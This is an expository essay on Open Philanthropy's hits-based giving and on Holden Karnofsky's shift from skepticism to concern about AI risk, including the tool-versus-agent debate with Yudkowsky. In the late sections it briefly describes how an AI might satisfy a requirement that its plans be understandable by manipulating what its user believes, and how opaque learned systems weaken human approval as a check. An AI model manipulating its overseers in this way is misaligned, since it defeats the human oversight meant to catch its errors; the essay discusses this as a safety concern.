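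- Payoffs have to grow faster than the odds shrink. A 10% chance must offer more than 5,000 deaths prevented to beat the certain grant, and a 1% chance must offer more than 50,000.
- The funder has to judge the odds fairly well. If the 10% chance is really 5%, the gamble is worth 250 deaths prevented, half as much as the safe grant.
- Failure must do little harm. If the unsuccessful project caused 50 deaths, the expected value would drop from 500 to 455.

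A funder who wants to see results also needs to make many grants. Ten independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, leave a 35% chance that all of them fail, while fifty leave only about 0.5%. If each grant has a 1% chance of success, even fifty leave a 60% chance that all of them fail. Grants that depend on the same belief, such as that the suffering of chickens matters, are not independent, because they all fail if the belief is wrong.

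None of these premises follows from the arithmetic. Karnofsky cited philanthropy's past successes, its unusual freedom and the example of venture capital to support the view that long shots are often the best grants.

### What past successes can establish

His best-known example was the Green Revolution. In the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation began paying a team of agricultural scientists, including Norman Borlaug, to breed better crops for poor countries, starting in Mexico. Karnofsky quoted Wikipedia's statement that the resulting harvests are credited with saving over a billion people from starvation.

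MPR News' *On Norman Borlaug* (2009) reports that Glenn Davis Stone, an environmental anthropologist, disputes that number and believes Borlaug saved nobody. Stone thinks the American government promoted the legend because it needed a humanitarian triumph in Asia during the Cold War, and that the biotechnology industry promotes it now to make genetically modified crops look good.

Economists have better evidence on income. In *Two Blades of Grass*, Gollin, Hansen and Wingender (2021) estimated the effect of the new varieties by comparing places that could benefit from them at different times and to different degrees. The varieties raised yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. A ten-year delay would have cost developing countries 17% of their income per person in 2010 and made their population 223 million larger, since higher yields slowed population growth. The population figure doesn't show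 how many lives the crops saved, because it reflects births as well as deaths. The total loss of income, about $83 trillion, would have exceeded the cost of developing the crops "by several orders of magnitude" (*Two Blades of Grass*, quoted in Blattman, *The most important economic event of the past century*).

By that estimate, the foundation did an enormous amount of good even if it only brought the Green Revolution forward by ten years. This helps answer a common doubt about philanthropic successes, that someone else would have paid for the work eventually.

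The contraceptive pill cost far less. According to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, the birth control campaigner Margaret Sanger had the idea and the endocrinologist Gregory Pincus had the research team, but they could not proceed without a $40,000 cheque from Katharine McCormick. Karnofsky relied on a book by Jonathan Eig, who credits McCormick as the only funder of the crucial early research. Governments were not interested. Karnofsky recalled in the interview that the makers first had to sell the pill for another purpose, with a label warning that it might prevent pregnancy, which served as the advertisement.

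The third success was political. Steven Teles, a political scientist, argues that conservative donors changed how the American legal profession works by putting large sums into long-term projects whose results they couldn't predict. Karnofsky said he had chosen his examples for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. That caveat matters most here, because many Americans might think this effect was bad. The example shows that a risky bet can achieve what the donors wanted, but a funder trying to do good also needs to know whether the result was good.

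Political successes are also the hardest to verify. In *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, Karnofsky found no study of the overall return on such giving and thought that the biggest claims were generally the most difficult to assess. His example was the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's campaign against smoking. The foundation spent about $700 million, so if the campaign reduced the number of smokers by 10 million, it cost $70 per person. That would compare well with the $80 per year of life he then estimated for GiveWell's top charity. But the foundation had funded research, careers and campaigns across many states for years, and separating its influence from everything else that affected smoking would be a huge project.

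The obvious weakness in this history is that Karnofsky had collected successes. His main source was a casebook of 100 of the most successful foundation projects since 1900. In *Philanthropy's Success Stories*, Karnofsky (2012) had himself complained that the casebook included no failures for comparison, so nobody could work out how often such projects succeed.

He also found a reason in the casebook to doubt that the past is a good guide. Of the 14 cases he found most impressive, nine dated from before 1950, although only 22 of the 100 cases were that old. That is about four in ten of the early projects and one in sixteen of the later ones. Recent projects have had less time to show results, but he suggested that the field had become more crowded. American governments spent 0.26% of national income on health in 1902 and about 7% in 2009, which leaves fewer basic gaps for a foundation to fill.

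Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris in 2018 that the cases were "cherry-picked" but had persuaded him anyway, because one such success would make up for so many failures. This is a good reply because the numbers are so large. Even if the Green Revolution saved only 1% of the billion lives credited to it, saving those 10 million people at about $5,000 each, GiveWell's figure for malaria nets, would cost $50 billion. A foundation could therefore spend tens of billions on failed projects and still save more lives per dollar than malaria nets would, if it funded one success of that size.

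Open Philanthropy might spend the money and never find a hit. When asked at the 2017 event whether hits-based giving had historically done better than giving with measurable results, Karnofsky said he didn't know. He thought the failures were too hard to find for anyone to calculate a return. But he thought there were enough big successes to make it "worth a shot", and said part of Open Philanthropy's purpose was to try it and keep track of the results.

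### What freedom and venture capital add

Philanthropists have less money than governments or investors, but they don't have to win elections or make a profit. They can pay for an idea too new to have any evidence, wait decades for a result, or support something that takes years of study to appreciate. Karnofsky concluded that they are best suited to funding projects with a low chance of success and a very large payoff.

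This is a good argument about where a foundation's money is least likely to duplicate someone else's. It gives little reason to think the neglected projects are good, since other funders may have rejected them for sound reasons. A foundation that doesn't answer to voters or customers also doesn't hear their complaints. Karnofsky repeated a joke to Wiblin and Harris that once you become a philanthropist, you never tell a bad joke again, because everyone who hopes for a grant will laugh. He worried that a funder could do the wrong thing for years without hearing about it, and he wished he had more to suggest than hiring staff that people will be honest with.

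Still, public approval is a poor way to choose among the cases he cared about, because a funder who required it in the 1950s would have refused to fund the birth control pill.

Karnofsky referred readers to Paul Graham for the comparison with investing. Graham co-founded Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. In *Black Swan Farming*, Graham (2012) reported that the companies Y Combinator had funded were worth about $10 billion in total, and that Dropbox and Airbnb made up about three quarters of that. An investment that returns 10,000 times its cost can cover the loss of a thousand others of the same size and still leave the investor with about ten times the total invested.

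Graham also thought it was a mistake to pick the companies most likely to do reasonably well, because the chance of becoming huge is not a fixed fraction of the chance of surviving. A company started by a pair of 19-year-olds who aren't sure what to work on might be less likely to survive than one with a safer team, but more likely to become huge. The best ideas also tend to look bad at first, since otherwise somebody would already be pursuing them, though he added that the vast majority of ideas that look bad are bad.

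The analogy shows that a portfolio made up mostly of failures can do very well when outcomes are this unequal. Establishing whether outcomes in charity are as unequal requires evidence about charity, not investors' returns.

Investors also eventually learn what their companies are worth, and those who keep choosing badly run out of money, whereas a foundation can keep funding worthless projects until it chooses to stop. Investors in a failed company lose only the money they put in, but a failed political campaign may set back the cause it was meant to help.

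Karnofsky thought the differences favoured giving, because a philanthropist doesn't need to capture any of the value and can support research that everyone can benefit from for free. Graham's experience also gives Karnofsky some support on feedback. Y Combinator had to wait about two years to recognise a big winner, and the one thing it could measure early, how many of its companies raised money from other investors, was misleading. But Karnofsky was prepared to wait much longer, for decades.

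### The requirements Open Philanthropy gave up

Karnofsky then asked whether each ordinary rule of careful giving would have prevented something like the Green Revolution. If a rule would systematically discourage the largest successes, he set it aside for this kind of giving, even if it was sensible elsewhere.

GiveWell's central requirement, strong evidence that a programme works, failed this test. Good evidence usually takes years of well-funded study, so an idea supported by it has probably already attracted other funders. Some work, such as scientific research or attempts to change policy, is hard to test in advance. Karnofsky thought most past hits had lacked evidence directly predicting success, though evidence had played some part. He also stopped requiring a high probability of success, because a funder usually needs strong evidence to justify such an estimate.

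He also would not defer to experts or conventional opinion, although he wanted to know what they thought. An idea that experts already accept is less likely to need money, and funding early work that later changes their minds is a good way to get a hit. In 2012 he had counted the lack of expert endorsements heavily against MIRI. He still thought it a bad sign if nobody with experience agreed with Open Philanthropy, but when experts disagreed with each other, Open Philanthropy might side with a few of them.

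Karnofsky also accepted controversy. He acknowledged that intelligent opponents are a reason for self-doubt, and that two groups spending money to defeat each other achieve nothing overall. He thought these were reasons to give to GiveWell's charities, but that a funder looking for hits had to set them aside. All of his historical examples had been controversial, and he believed other funders had not supported research on the pill because it was controversial.

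Karnofsky found it harder to give up full written justification, because GiveWell had built its reputation on it. He feared that staff would avoid good grants that were hard to explain publicly. One of his examples was macroeconomic stabilisation, the policies governments and central banks use to manage booms and recessions. Open Philanthropy had formed its views on this over years of discussion, and he thought the complexity that made them hard to summarise had also kept other donors away. Staff would therefore make the case for a grant internally, and other people would write the public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

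Five months later, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy had stopped describing every grant in detail. He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about AI risk that still only outlined the reasoning. He found that general readers, who could not see the full case, sent few useful criticisms, and he relied on specialists instead. This is circular, because telling readers less gives them less to criticise, and their lack of useful criticism can then seem to justify telling them less.

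Karnofsky had promised in April that readers would still be able to see the main arguments for and against a decision, the premises behind it and the process that led to it, and to learn what they could do to reach a confident view of their own. This standard was lower than GiveWell's, whose write-ups were supposed to persuade a stranger. He conceded that Open Philanthropy's write-ups often would not, and said that Open Philanthropy was mainly for major philanthropists with time to look into things themselves.

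Karnofsky's most unusual exemption was for friends. Other funders try hard to avoid conflicts of interest and groups whose members all agree. He lived in a house with other people interested in effective altruism, and he valued their judgement more than almost anyone's. He reasoned that if a few projects will account for most of a funder's impact, refusing to hear ideas from the people who best share its values could mean missing one of those projects. He admitted that friendship made it harder to judge a grant objectively, and he called for staff to disclose their relationships to decision-makers, search for the best counterarguments, understand the main issues themselves and consult colleagues without such ties.

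This argument leaves out the poor grants a funder would make by trusting friends and considers only the hits it would lose by excluding them. A bad idea also sounds better coming from a friend than from a stranger. GiveWell could catch such a mistake by looking at the trials, but Open Philanthropy had just decided that it would often make grants without any trials to look at.

Finally, Karnofsky gave up trying to look sensible. He expected outsiders to see many grants as speculation on thin evidence by people in a bubble, and he accepted a real risk that the outsiders would be right.

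The fact that hits usually look strange doesn't make strange ideas likely to be hits. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is a future hit, and that 90% of hits look odd and unproven, compared with half of all other proposals. Fewer than two in every 1,000 odd, unproven proposals would then be hits. To reach even the 10% success rate in Karnofsky's opening example, a funder would have to choose among them more than fifty times better than chance. Dropping the old rules keeps the hits under consideration, but the funder still needs another way to identify them.

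### Choosing without proof

Karnofsky said he could not be confident about what leads to hits, which are rare and probably hard to predict. Open Philanthropy would start from the importance, neglectedness and tractability of a cause, then imagine the best and worst plausible results of a project. It would use the best case to get a rough idea of how much was at stake, and the worst case to decide how cautious to be and how hard to look for objections.

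Most of his other principles were about people. He wanted a funder to understand a field deeply, or to find someone who did and build trust with them. He was wary of projects that look exciting at first sight, because if other funders like such a project, it doesn't need the money, and if they have passed it over, they may know of a problem with it. He thought only someone with unusual knowledge could recognise a good idea that others had missed.

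That person should also have the freedom to act. Karnofsky thought that when many people have to agree, they choose grants that are easy to defend but rarely extraordinary. He preferred to support strong leaders with few or no conditions instead of paying unremarkable ones to carry out a plan that appealed to Open Philanthropy. He hesitated to fund anything that would suit another funder or that conventional opinion already favored.

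By 2017 Open Philanthropy had turned this into a rule for its programme officers, the specialists who led its work on each cause. Karnofsky said at the San Francisco event that he and Tuna should find about half of an officer's grants, by value, convincing. For another 40%, it was enough that they could imagine agreeing if they knew more. The remaining 10% could go to grants whose case they did not understand. He told Wiblin and Harris that an officer could propose one of these in a short email, and that it went ahead after 24 hours unless somebody saw a serious danger.

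The approach then depends heavily on choosing the right officers. When Karnofsky interviewed candidates, he asked about ideas he had heard from others in the field, and he looked for someone who seemed "just a better version of us". Once they started, he questioned them about whatever made least sense to him. Such questioning should expose people who know only a narrow part of a subject or haven't considered the objections. It is much less likely to expose a mistake that the officer and Karnofsky share.

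### Boldness and arrogance

Karnofsky knew that a funder sounds arrogant if it ignores experts, trusts its friends and doesn't fully explain itself. He argued that people could tell hits-based giving from arrogance by how a funder behaves.

He wrote that arrogant people are certain they are right and imply that other people's causes are unimportant. Someone looking for hits can be excited about an idea and put a lot of money into it while saying openly that it may be wrong. Arrogant people also jump to conclusions, whereas good hits-based giving requires serious work on the case for and against an idea, even if the funder can't answer every objection to everyone's satisfaction.

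Karnofsky was most worried about people so sure of an unpopular idea that they lie, coerce others or break ordinary moral rules to advance it. A low chance of success does not excuse such behavior. He preferred to let people pursue the ideas that excite them, with the better ideas gaining support as their value becomes clear, rather than require everyone to agree beforehand. But he wanted people to be honest with each other as they did so.

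These are good standards of conduct, and outsiders can check some of them, such as whether a funder publishes its doubts. But a modest and well-read funder can still be wrong about the odds, so meeting the standards doesn't show that its bets are good. His preference for letting people try things also relies on results eventually showing which ideas are better. That works for a crop or a pill, but much less well when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that might never have happened anyway.

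### What Coefficient Giving has changed

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the page where the organisation now explains the approach, draws on the 2016 post and keeps its main argument. It reuses the pair of $1 million grants, the examples of the Green Revolution and the pill, and the comparison with venture capital. It replaces the conservative legal movement with the polio vaccine, which Jonas Salk developed with money from the March of Dimes, a charity, despite scientific scepticism. Few people think the polio vaccine was bad, so the new example avoids the question of whether a large effect was a good one.

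A more important change is a warning about uncertainty. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and that failed gambles can have real downsides. It therefore sees uncertainty as a practical reason to prefer safer grants, even when a riskier one appears better. The 2016 post had no such warning, although Karnofsky made a similar point about inflated estimates in 2011.

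Coefficient Giving could issue this warning without having become averse to risk. Optimism inflates estimates for long shots more than for safe bets, because a 1% chance is easily mistaken for 10%, while a 95% chance can't be overstated by much. A funder that corrects for this will move towards safer grants while still trying to maximise expected value. But the warning is an admission that the estimates behind the boldest grants are the least reliable.

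The organisation now also has a numerical threshold in global health and wellbeing, where its methods are most developed. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* sets it at a return of about 2,000 times the money spent, or roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. A near-certain return of 3,000 times the cost would qualify, and so would a 10% chance of a return of 30,000 times the cost.

One example is a $350,000 grant to develop a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. To have a large effect, the scanner has to pass validation, national regulators have to use it, and they then have to get lead out of the market. Coefficient Giving estimated the probability of each step and calculated a return of about 6,500 times the cost. This is well above the threshold, but if each of the three probabilities were overestimated by a factor of 1.5, the return would be just over 1,900 times the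 cost, which is below the threshold. Coefficient Giving may skip the full calculation for very small grants and for those that are hard to model.

The expected pattern of results has also changed. In 2017 Karnofsky described being content if nine out of ten grants had no impact. Coefficient Giving now expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good. Berger writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he once expected the best grants to be either very safe or very risky, because he thought anything in between would have weaker feedback than malaria nets without the enormous upside of a long shot. He has since found that policy work and scientific research in that middle range can compete with the best health charities.

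This is consistent with treating the two $1 million grants as equally good, since a funder indifferent to risk should expect to find good opportunities at every level of risk. It fits less well with the suspicion that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail.

Coefficient Giving also says that it tries to fund only groups with clear goals and legible outputs, and that it turns down a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. The 2016 post had no such condition, but by 2017 Open Philanthropy's internal form for proposing a grant already included questions about what success would look like and how the organization would decide whether to renew the grant.

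When someone at the 2017 event asked what Open Philanthropy could predict about global catastrophic risks, Karnofsky suggested counting the researchers working on AI safety and asking trusted advisers how good their papers were. Both are measures of output rather than benefit, and they could rise for years before anyone knew whether the risk had fallen.

Coefficient Giving also puts more emphasis on past achievement than Karnofsky did in 2016. He asked for strong leaders, but Coefficient Giving now looks for individuals and teams with excellent records, and it reports that past performance predicts future results. This returns to the record of achievement he wanted from MIRI in 2012. It also makes the approach a little less like Graham's, since his 19-year-olds had no record.

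The page no longer includes the passages defending conflicts of interest, intellectual bubbles and the appearance of overconfidence. It now advises staff to act decisively "but not overconfidently", which means stating their doubts, forecasting the odds of success and tracking how the forecasts turn out.

Open Philanthropy also began experimenting with forecasting around the time of the original post, in early 2016 according to its *Internal Forecasts*. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 predictions, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. Their confidence matched the results reasonably well, except when they were more than 90% sure. Those predictions came true only slightly more than half the time, although there were just eight of them.

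Staff were not as good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not. Prieto measured this with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, while a perfect forecaster would score 0 and someone who always says 50% would score 0.25.

Most of the predictions were about the near future, and only 13% were about outcomes four or more years away. One was a 60% chance that a grantee would hire analysts within three months, and another was an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. Forecasts like these can show that an officer understands a grantee, but a project can meet all its early targets without becoming a hit. The forecasts are also a weaker check than an outside evaluation, because the forecasting section of the form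 was optional and staff typically scored their own predictions.

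## How Holden Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk

In 2012, Karnofsky advised donors not to fund MIRI, but by 2016 he was making AI risk, the problem MIRI worked on, one of Open Philanthropy's main causes. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from a skeptic of such work to an advocate. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, a personal document he posted the same day, gives his reasons at much greater length. He thought his private opinions were worth publishing because so much at Open Philanthropy depended on a few people's judgement. He compared the organization to a hedge fund, whose strategy can shift when its leaders come to see the world differently.

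Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, about the effective altruism community, and about how much a good idea needs feedback loops. Each change made the others easier. Effective altruists had introduced him to AI risk, so taking it seriously raised his opinion of them, which made him more willing to believe they had thought their arguments through. But their case relied on reasoning about machines nobody had built, and he could accept little of it while he believed that untested reasoning almost always fails.

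### Why the experts were silent

Karnofsky assumed that any important subject has a community of experts, so in 2012 he took MIRI's lack of endorsements as a sign of strong counterarguments. He suspected that the main counterargument was the difference between tools and agents, because his friends in technical fields found the idea of a tool intuitive and no MIRI supporter had given him a good reason to expect agents.

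Experts who have privately refuted an argument look the same from outside as experts who have never considered it. If you think it 80% likely that the experts have a strong reply and 20% likely that they have never considered the argument, their silence shouldn't change those figures, because it is about as likely in either case. You learn more when something prompts them to respond, such as a prominent book that presents the argument. If the chance of no strong reply to the book was 10% if the experts had one ready and 60% if they didn't, then seeing no strong reply lowers the probability that they had one from 80% to 40%.

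Karnofsky came across evidence of this kind over about two years. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI and machine learning. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's questions, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the risk.

In January 2014, Karnofsky and his colleagues began a short investigation of AI risk. They initially focused on why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. By June, Karnofsky and Berger disagreed about the answer. In GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas* (2014), Berger was inclined to defer to most AI researchers, who did not seem to regard powerful autonomous agents as a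 substantial risk. He was still interested in the cause, partly because he had not seen a rigorous public assessment by credible researchers that justified their lack of concern. Karnofsky added a note to the post saying he found the cause considerably more promising than Berger did. He asked whether the inactivity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or a failure to do something useful, and guessed that it was a failure.

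Karnofsky had already partly changed his mind when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that summer. He had skimmed the book beforehand and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted much favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky's friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He read the published criticisms, including a discussion on Edge.org that GiveWell considered broadly representative of the case against, and did not find them compelling. None of the AI researchers he read used his distinction between tools and agents, so it was unlikely to explain their earlier silence. He called the book and its reception the most dramatic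 part of this change in his views.

Karnofsky and his colleagues paused their own investigation when they heard that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, was planning a conference on AI. It took place in Puerto Rico in early 2015, and Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt attended for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy (2015) took the open letter that followed as fairly clear evidence that a wide variety of experts saw real risks and thought useful research could begin. In 2016, Karnofsky was more cautious about the letter, noting that its statements were broad and did not clearly endorse Bostrom's arguments. But given everything he knew by then, including what he had heard from the conference, he considered his guess about hidden counterarguments disproved.

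Karnofsky concluded that there were no experts on AI risk, not that experts agreed with MIRI. The subject combined technical and social questions, had no direct connection to any recognisable near-term problem, and did not belong to any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

Karnofsky did not change his mind for the reasons he had expected. He had told Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who supported MIRI, in an email that he would change his mind if someone convinced him on the substance or if there were "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I" (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). That consensus never formed. Instead, he stopped believing that such a group of people existed, which removed his main reason for doubting an argument whose logic he had always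 been able to follow.

By waiting for signs from other people, Karnofsky also risked acting too late. Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research soon after the conference, and Karnofsky worried that the cause had stopped being neglected just as he came to see the case for it. He decided there was still room for more funding. During 2015, Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute's research grants and paid a contractor, Daniel Dewey, to survey the field. Karnofsky also revised his view of how soon very powerful AI might arrive.

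### Learning machines and the tool argument

Karnofsky had also changed his mind about the kind of machine people were likely to build. In his emails to Tallinn, he had sketched in a few lines of code a tool that would work like Google Maps for any goal. Only one step, predicting the outcome of each possible action, would need abilities that people and computers did not yet have.

He expected programmers to write that step themselves, once they understood how people make predictions. A program could teach itself chess by trial and error, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, but he thought a program could learn general intelligence in this way only if someone simulated the entire world. Even in chess, he pointed out, the best programs owed their strength to algorithms that people had written. (DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to play superhuman chess from the rules alone,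 appeared in 2017, after he had changed his mind.)

Two methods that became prominent over the next few years made this picture less plausible. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a reward based on the results, and adjusts itself to get more reward. This produces an agent directly, without a separate predictor that reports to a person. In deep learning, a program adjusts a huge number of numerical settings until its outputs fit the data. The settings may work very well, but people can't read them as rules, so someone who asks why the program recommends an action may not get a usable answer. A human who approves plans without understanding them adds much less safety than Karnofsky had hoped.

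Karnofsky had known that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that the workings of a powerful program might be very hard to follow, but he had thought both unlikely. By 2016 he saw a greater risk that the tool approach would prove infeasible, although he still thought it had some potential. This was the most technical part of his change of mind, but even here he mentioned both the new methods and the excitement around them.

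### Reasoning without feedback loops

When Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, he believed that any one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable. He thought good ideas came from feedback loops, from hearing many people's criticisms, and from competition, which spreads whatever succeeds. He already believed in hits, but he thought they came about the same way. To judge whether a project might become a hit, he would look at the people involved and at how many chances they would have to stumble on something unexpected, rather than estimate how many lives it could save.

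GiveWell was meant to give charities some of the feedback they lacked. Karnofsky saw AI risk as a particularly clear case of people relying on argument alone, with no prospect of such feedback and little contact with relevant experts.

He found that history did not fit this view as well as he had expected. Many of the philanthropic successes he studied had involved relatively little feedback and had turned out close to the original plan. Bell Labs (part of a telephone company), Xerox PARC (part of a copier company) and DARPA (part of the Pentagon) were research organisations that had faced very little competition or accountability and had produced a great deal of value by explicitly aiming for long-run results. Individual thinkers also impressed him. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used fairly simple logic to argue for abolishing slavery, giving women equal rights and decriminalising homosexual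 acts, long before most people agreed. Karnofsky also mentioned the philosopher Immanuel Kant's work on astronomy and the chemist Svante Arrhenius's work on the greenhouse effect.

Like the casebook of foundation projects, this history over-represents successes, and Karnofsky tried to allow for that. He argued that many scientists had made several contributions, sometimes in unrelated fields, which would be hard to explain by luck. He also looked up famous scientists to see how badly they had gone wrong outside their own subjects. He found some examples, such as Linus Pauling's advocacy of vitamin C, but fewer than he expected.

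These checks help, but they all start with famous people and leave out everyone who reasoned just as confidently and got nowhere. Bentham is also a doubtful test of foresight. People call his moral views prescient because they now share them, and his influence may be part of the reason they do. Predicting what an unbuilt machine will do is a different task, and such a prediction can be plainly wrong.

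Karnofsky had started out thinking that feedback loops were necessary for doing good, but he now saw "some scope for more speculative, intellectual approaches". The history can support this modest conclusion, because a few good examples are enough to show that such approaches can work, though not how often they do.

His experience with charities pushed him in the same direction. GiveWell found it much harder to measure results than he had anticipated, so under his original theory, charities should have been even less effective than he thought. But he saw fewer problems on site visits than he expected, and he became less pessimistic.

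### The community he had doubted

Carl Shulman, Michael Vassar (later at MIRI) and others introduced Karnofsky to AI risk in 2007. They wrote mostly about how to think clearly and did not yet call themselves effective altruists. Karnofsky enjoyed their company and their blunt, explicit way of arguing. He then began to distrust this enjoyment, because he suspected that he and they gave too much weight to arguments expressed in a particular kind of language. He resolved to become more like people who had accomplished a lot, even if their way of reasoning felt less natural to him.

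He also disliked that these people drew such large conclusions from short arguments. Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* argues in about five pages that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should concentrate on minimising existential risk. Karnofsky tried such arguments on his friends, who generally found that they "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". His acquaintances in the community suspected that he was rejecting their ideas just because they sounded absurd. He had considered this, and replied that he was weighing the strange conclusions together with the thin arguments and the community's few real-world achievements.

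Karnofsky's opinion of key staff at MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute improved as he got to know them. He found that they generally expected to give positive reasons for thinking that an important scenario had at least a 1% or 10% chance of happening. Some had investigated the practical and factual questions in depth, and Shulman particularly impressed him. The accomplished people he had wanted to imitate were less useful guides. Many were too busy to think about these subjects, or had developed habits of thought that suited their own work. A successful machine learning researcher, for example, might never have had time to consider the long-term risks of AI.

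Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining Open Philanthropy and passed on many of the community's views. Beckstead also led Open Philanthropy's new grants to help effective altruism grow, which Karnofsky had been unwilling to make.

Karnofsky also came to think more highly of the effective altruism community because Open Philanthropy kept reaching the same conclusions. Between 2013 and 2015 it compared causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and several of the ones effective altruists were most excited about did very well, including farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the two groups had reached their conclusions separately, but GiveWell's staff had already been consulting the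 community. GiveWell reported in June 2014 that most of the people it could find who compared global catastrophic risks seemed to be connected to effective altruism.

Karnofsky's three changes of mind also supported each other in a way that could count the same evidence twice. He saw the attention to AI risk as one of the effective altruism community's accomplishments, and his better opinion of the community gave him a reason to trust its arguments about AI. Suppose he had begun with odds of 1 to 4 that AI risk was an outstanding cause, and the reception of *Superintelligence* should have tripled them to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If the same reception also made him trust effective altruists more, and he tripled the odds again because they believed in the cause, he would get 9 to 4, or 69%.

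His account doesn't make clear whether he did this. Some of his evidence, such as the history of Bell Labs and the difficulty of interpreting neural networks, was independent of effective altruists' opinions. But in 2011 he had insisted that a surprising claim needs several independent checks, and in 2016 he didn't estimate how independent his pieces of evidence were.

### What he kept

Karnofsky kept some of his older views. He still thought feedback loops and competition were very powerful, and that a funder should be more careful with projects that lacked them. He believed that much of the effective altruism community, including the people he most admired, still paid too little attention to both.

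He also still refused to bet on an idea that sounded logical and had no obvious flaw until someone had investigated it thoroughly. He now planned, however, to start investigating strange but important arguments sooner and to spend more time on them. When experts were silent about one, he would need less proof before deciding that they had ignored it rather than refuted it.

Karnofsky thought donors with very little time had good reason to keep something close to his old standard and support GiveWell's charities. He rejected the claim that this was irrational for anyone who cared about future generations. His new standard therefore applied mainly to people who could investigate, and it required them to do so thoroughly. Months of study can expose a bad argument, but they do not provide the missing feedback.

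### The case that he was late

Karnofsky asked himself whether he had been "mistaken", which he considered worse than being wrong. It meant that he could easily have changed his mind sooner, or that he had held his views because he was stubborn, wanted to avoid people of low status, or had failed to understand the argument. He knew of no good way to check, but he did not feel that he had been mistaken. He had talked at length with people who disagreed and who pointed out possible fallacies, and he had considered whether his motives were bad. He thought new observations had gradually changed his mind. He accepted that some people had learned more than he had with similar effort and had rationally disagreed with him. He also thought it very possible that his current views were "as flawed as (or more flawed than) my previous ones".

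Rationalists can respond that the most important observations were not new. Karnofsky had offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies to his 2012 critique. MIRI's replies totaled 13,940 words, according to Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), and included an essay by Yudkowsky on tools and agents.

Yudkowsky disputed the claim that nearly all software behaves like a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve the trades. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they deal with.

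Yudkowsky also argued that displaying an answer gives little protection if nobody can check it. If a user asks why a chess computer recommends a move, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. If a program offers a DNA sequence that it says will cure cancer, the user may have to trust that it works. Programmers could require plans to be understandable, but they would then have to define understanding, and a program might meet their definition by manipulating what the user believes. He concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same specialists as building a safe agent.

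Karnofsky answered that ordinary software can work very differently from a human mind and still explain its results, as Google Maps does with its routes. Yudkowsky pointed to the algorithm that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it made a particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its designers had good ways of finding out. Four years later he cited the difficulty of seeing inside deep learning systems as a reason for changing his mind.

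Yudkowsky had even pointed out to Karnofsky that several prominent figures in AI, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, had not proposed tools as the obvious answer. The leading AI textbook, co-written by Stuart Russell, whose agreement in 2014 so impressed Karnofsky, discussed the risk for three and a half pages without mentioning the idea. If the distinction explained the experts' silence, somebody should have brought it up. Karnofsky drew this inference after *Superintelligence* came out, but he could have drawn it in 2012. Muehlhauser said MIRI lacked endorsements simply because it had not tried very hard to get any.

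In his February 2011 interview with MIRI's staff, Karnofsky suggested that the people best placed to judge MIRI's arguments might be "more or less ignoring" them. The staff told him that Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal and had not found one. In May, Tallinn told him that the AI developers he had spoken to weren't necessarily aware of the problem. So Karnofsky had heard this explanation, and some support for it, about four years before he accepted it.

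On this view, Karnofsky changed his mind because an Oxford professor had published the arguments and respectable people had taken notice. Karnofsky himself said that the book's message closely resembled MIRI's, and an argument does not become more likely to be true because someone more prestigious repeats it.

Yudkowsky later developed a general case against this kind of deference in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argued that a consensus deserves trust when somebody would gain by correcting its mistakes. Traders who notice that a share is mispriced can make money by acting on it, so an amateur should not expect to beat the market. But he thought the Bank of Japan had kept monetary policy too tight for years, at enormous cost to the country. The officials responsible did not suffer for the error, and outsiders who spotted it could not profit by fixing it. He therefore thought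 an amateur who followed the economic arguments could reasonably conclude that the bank was wrong.

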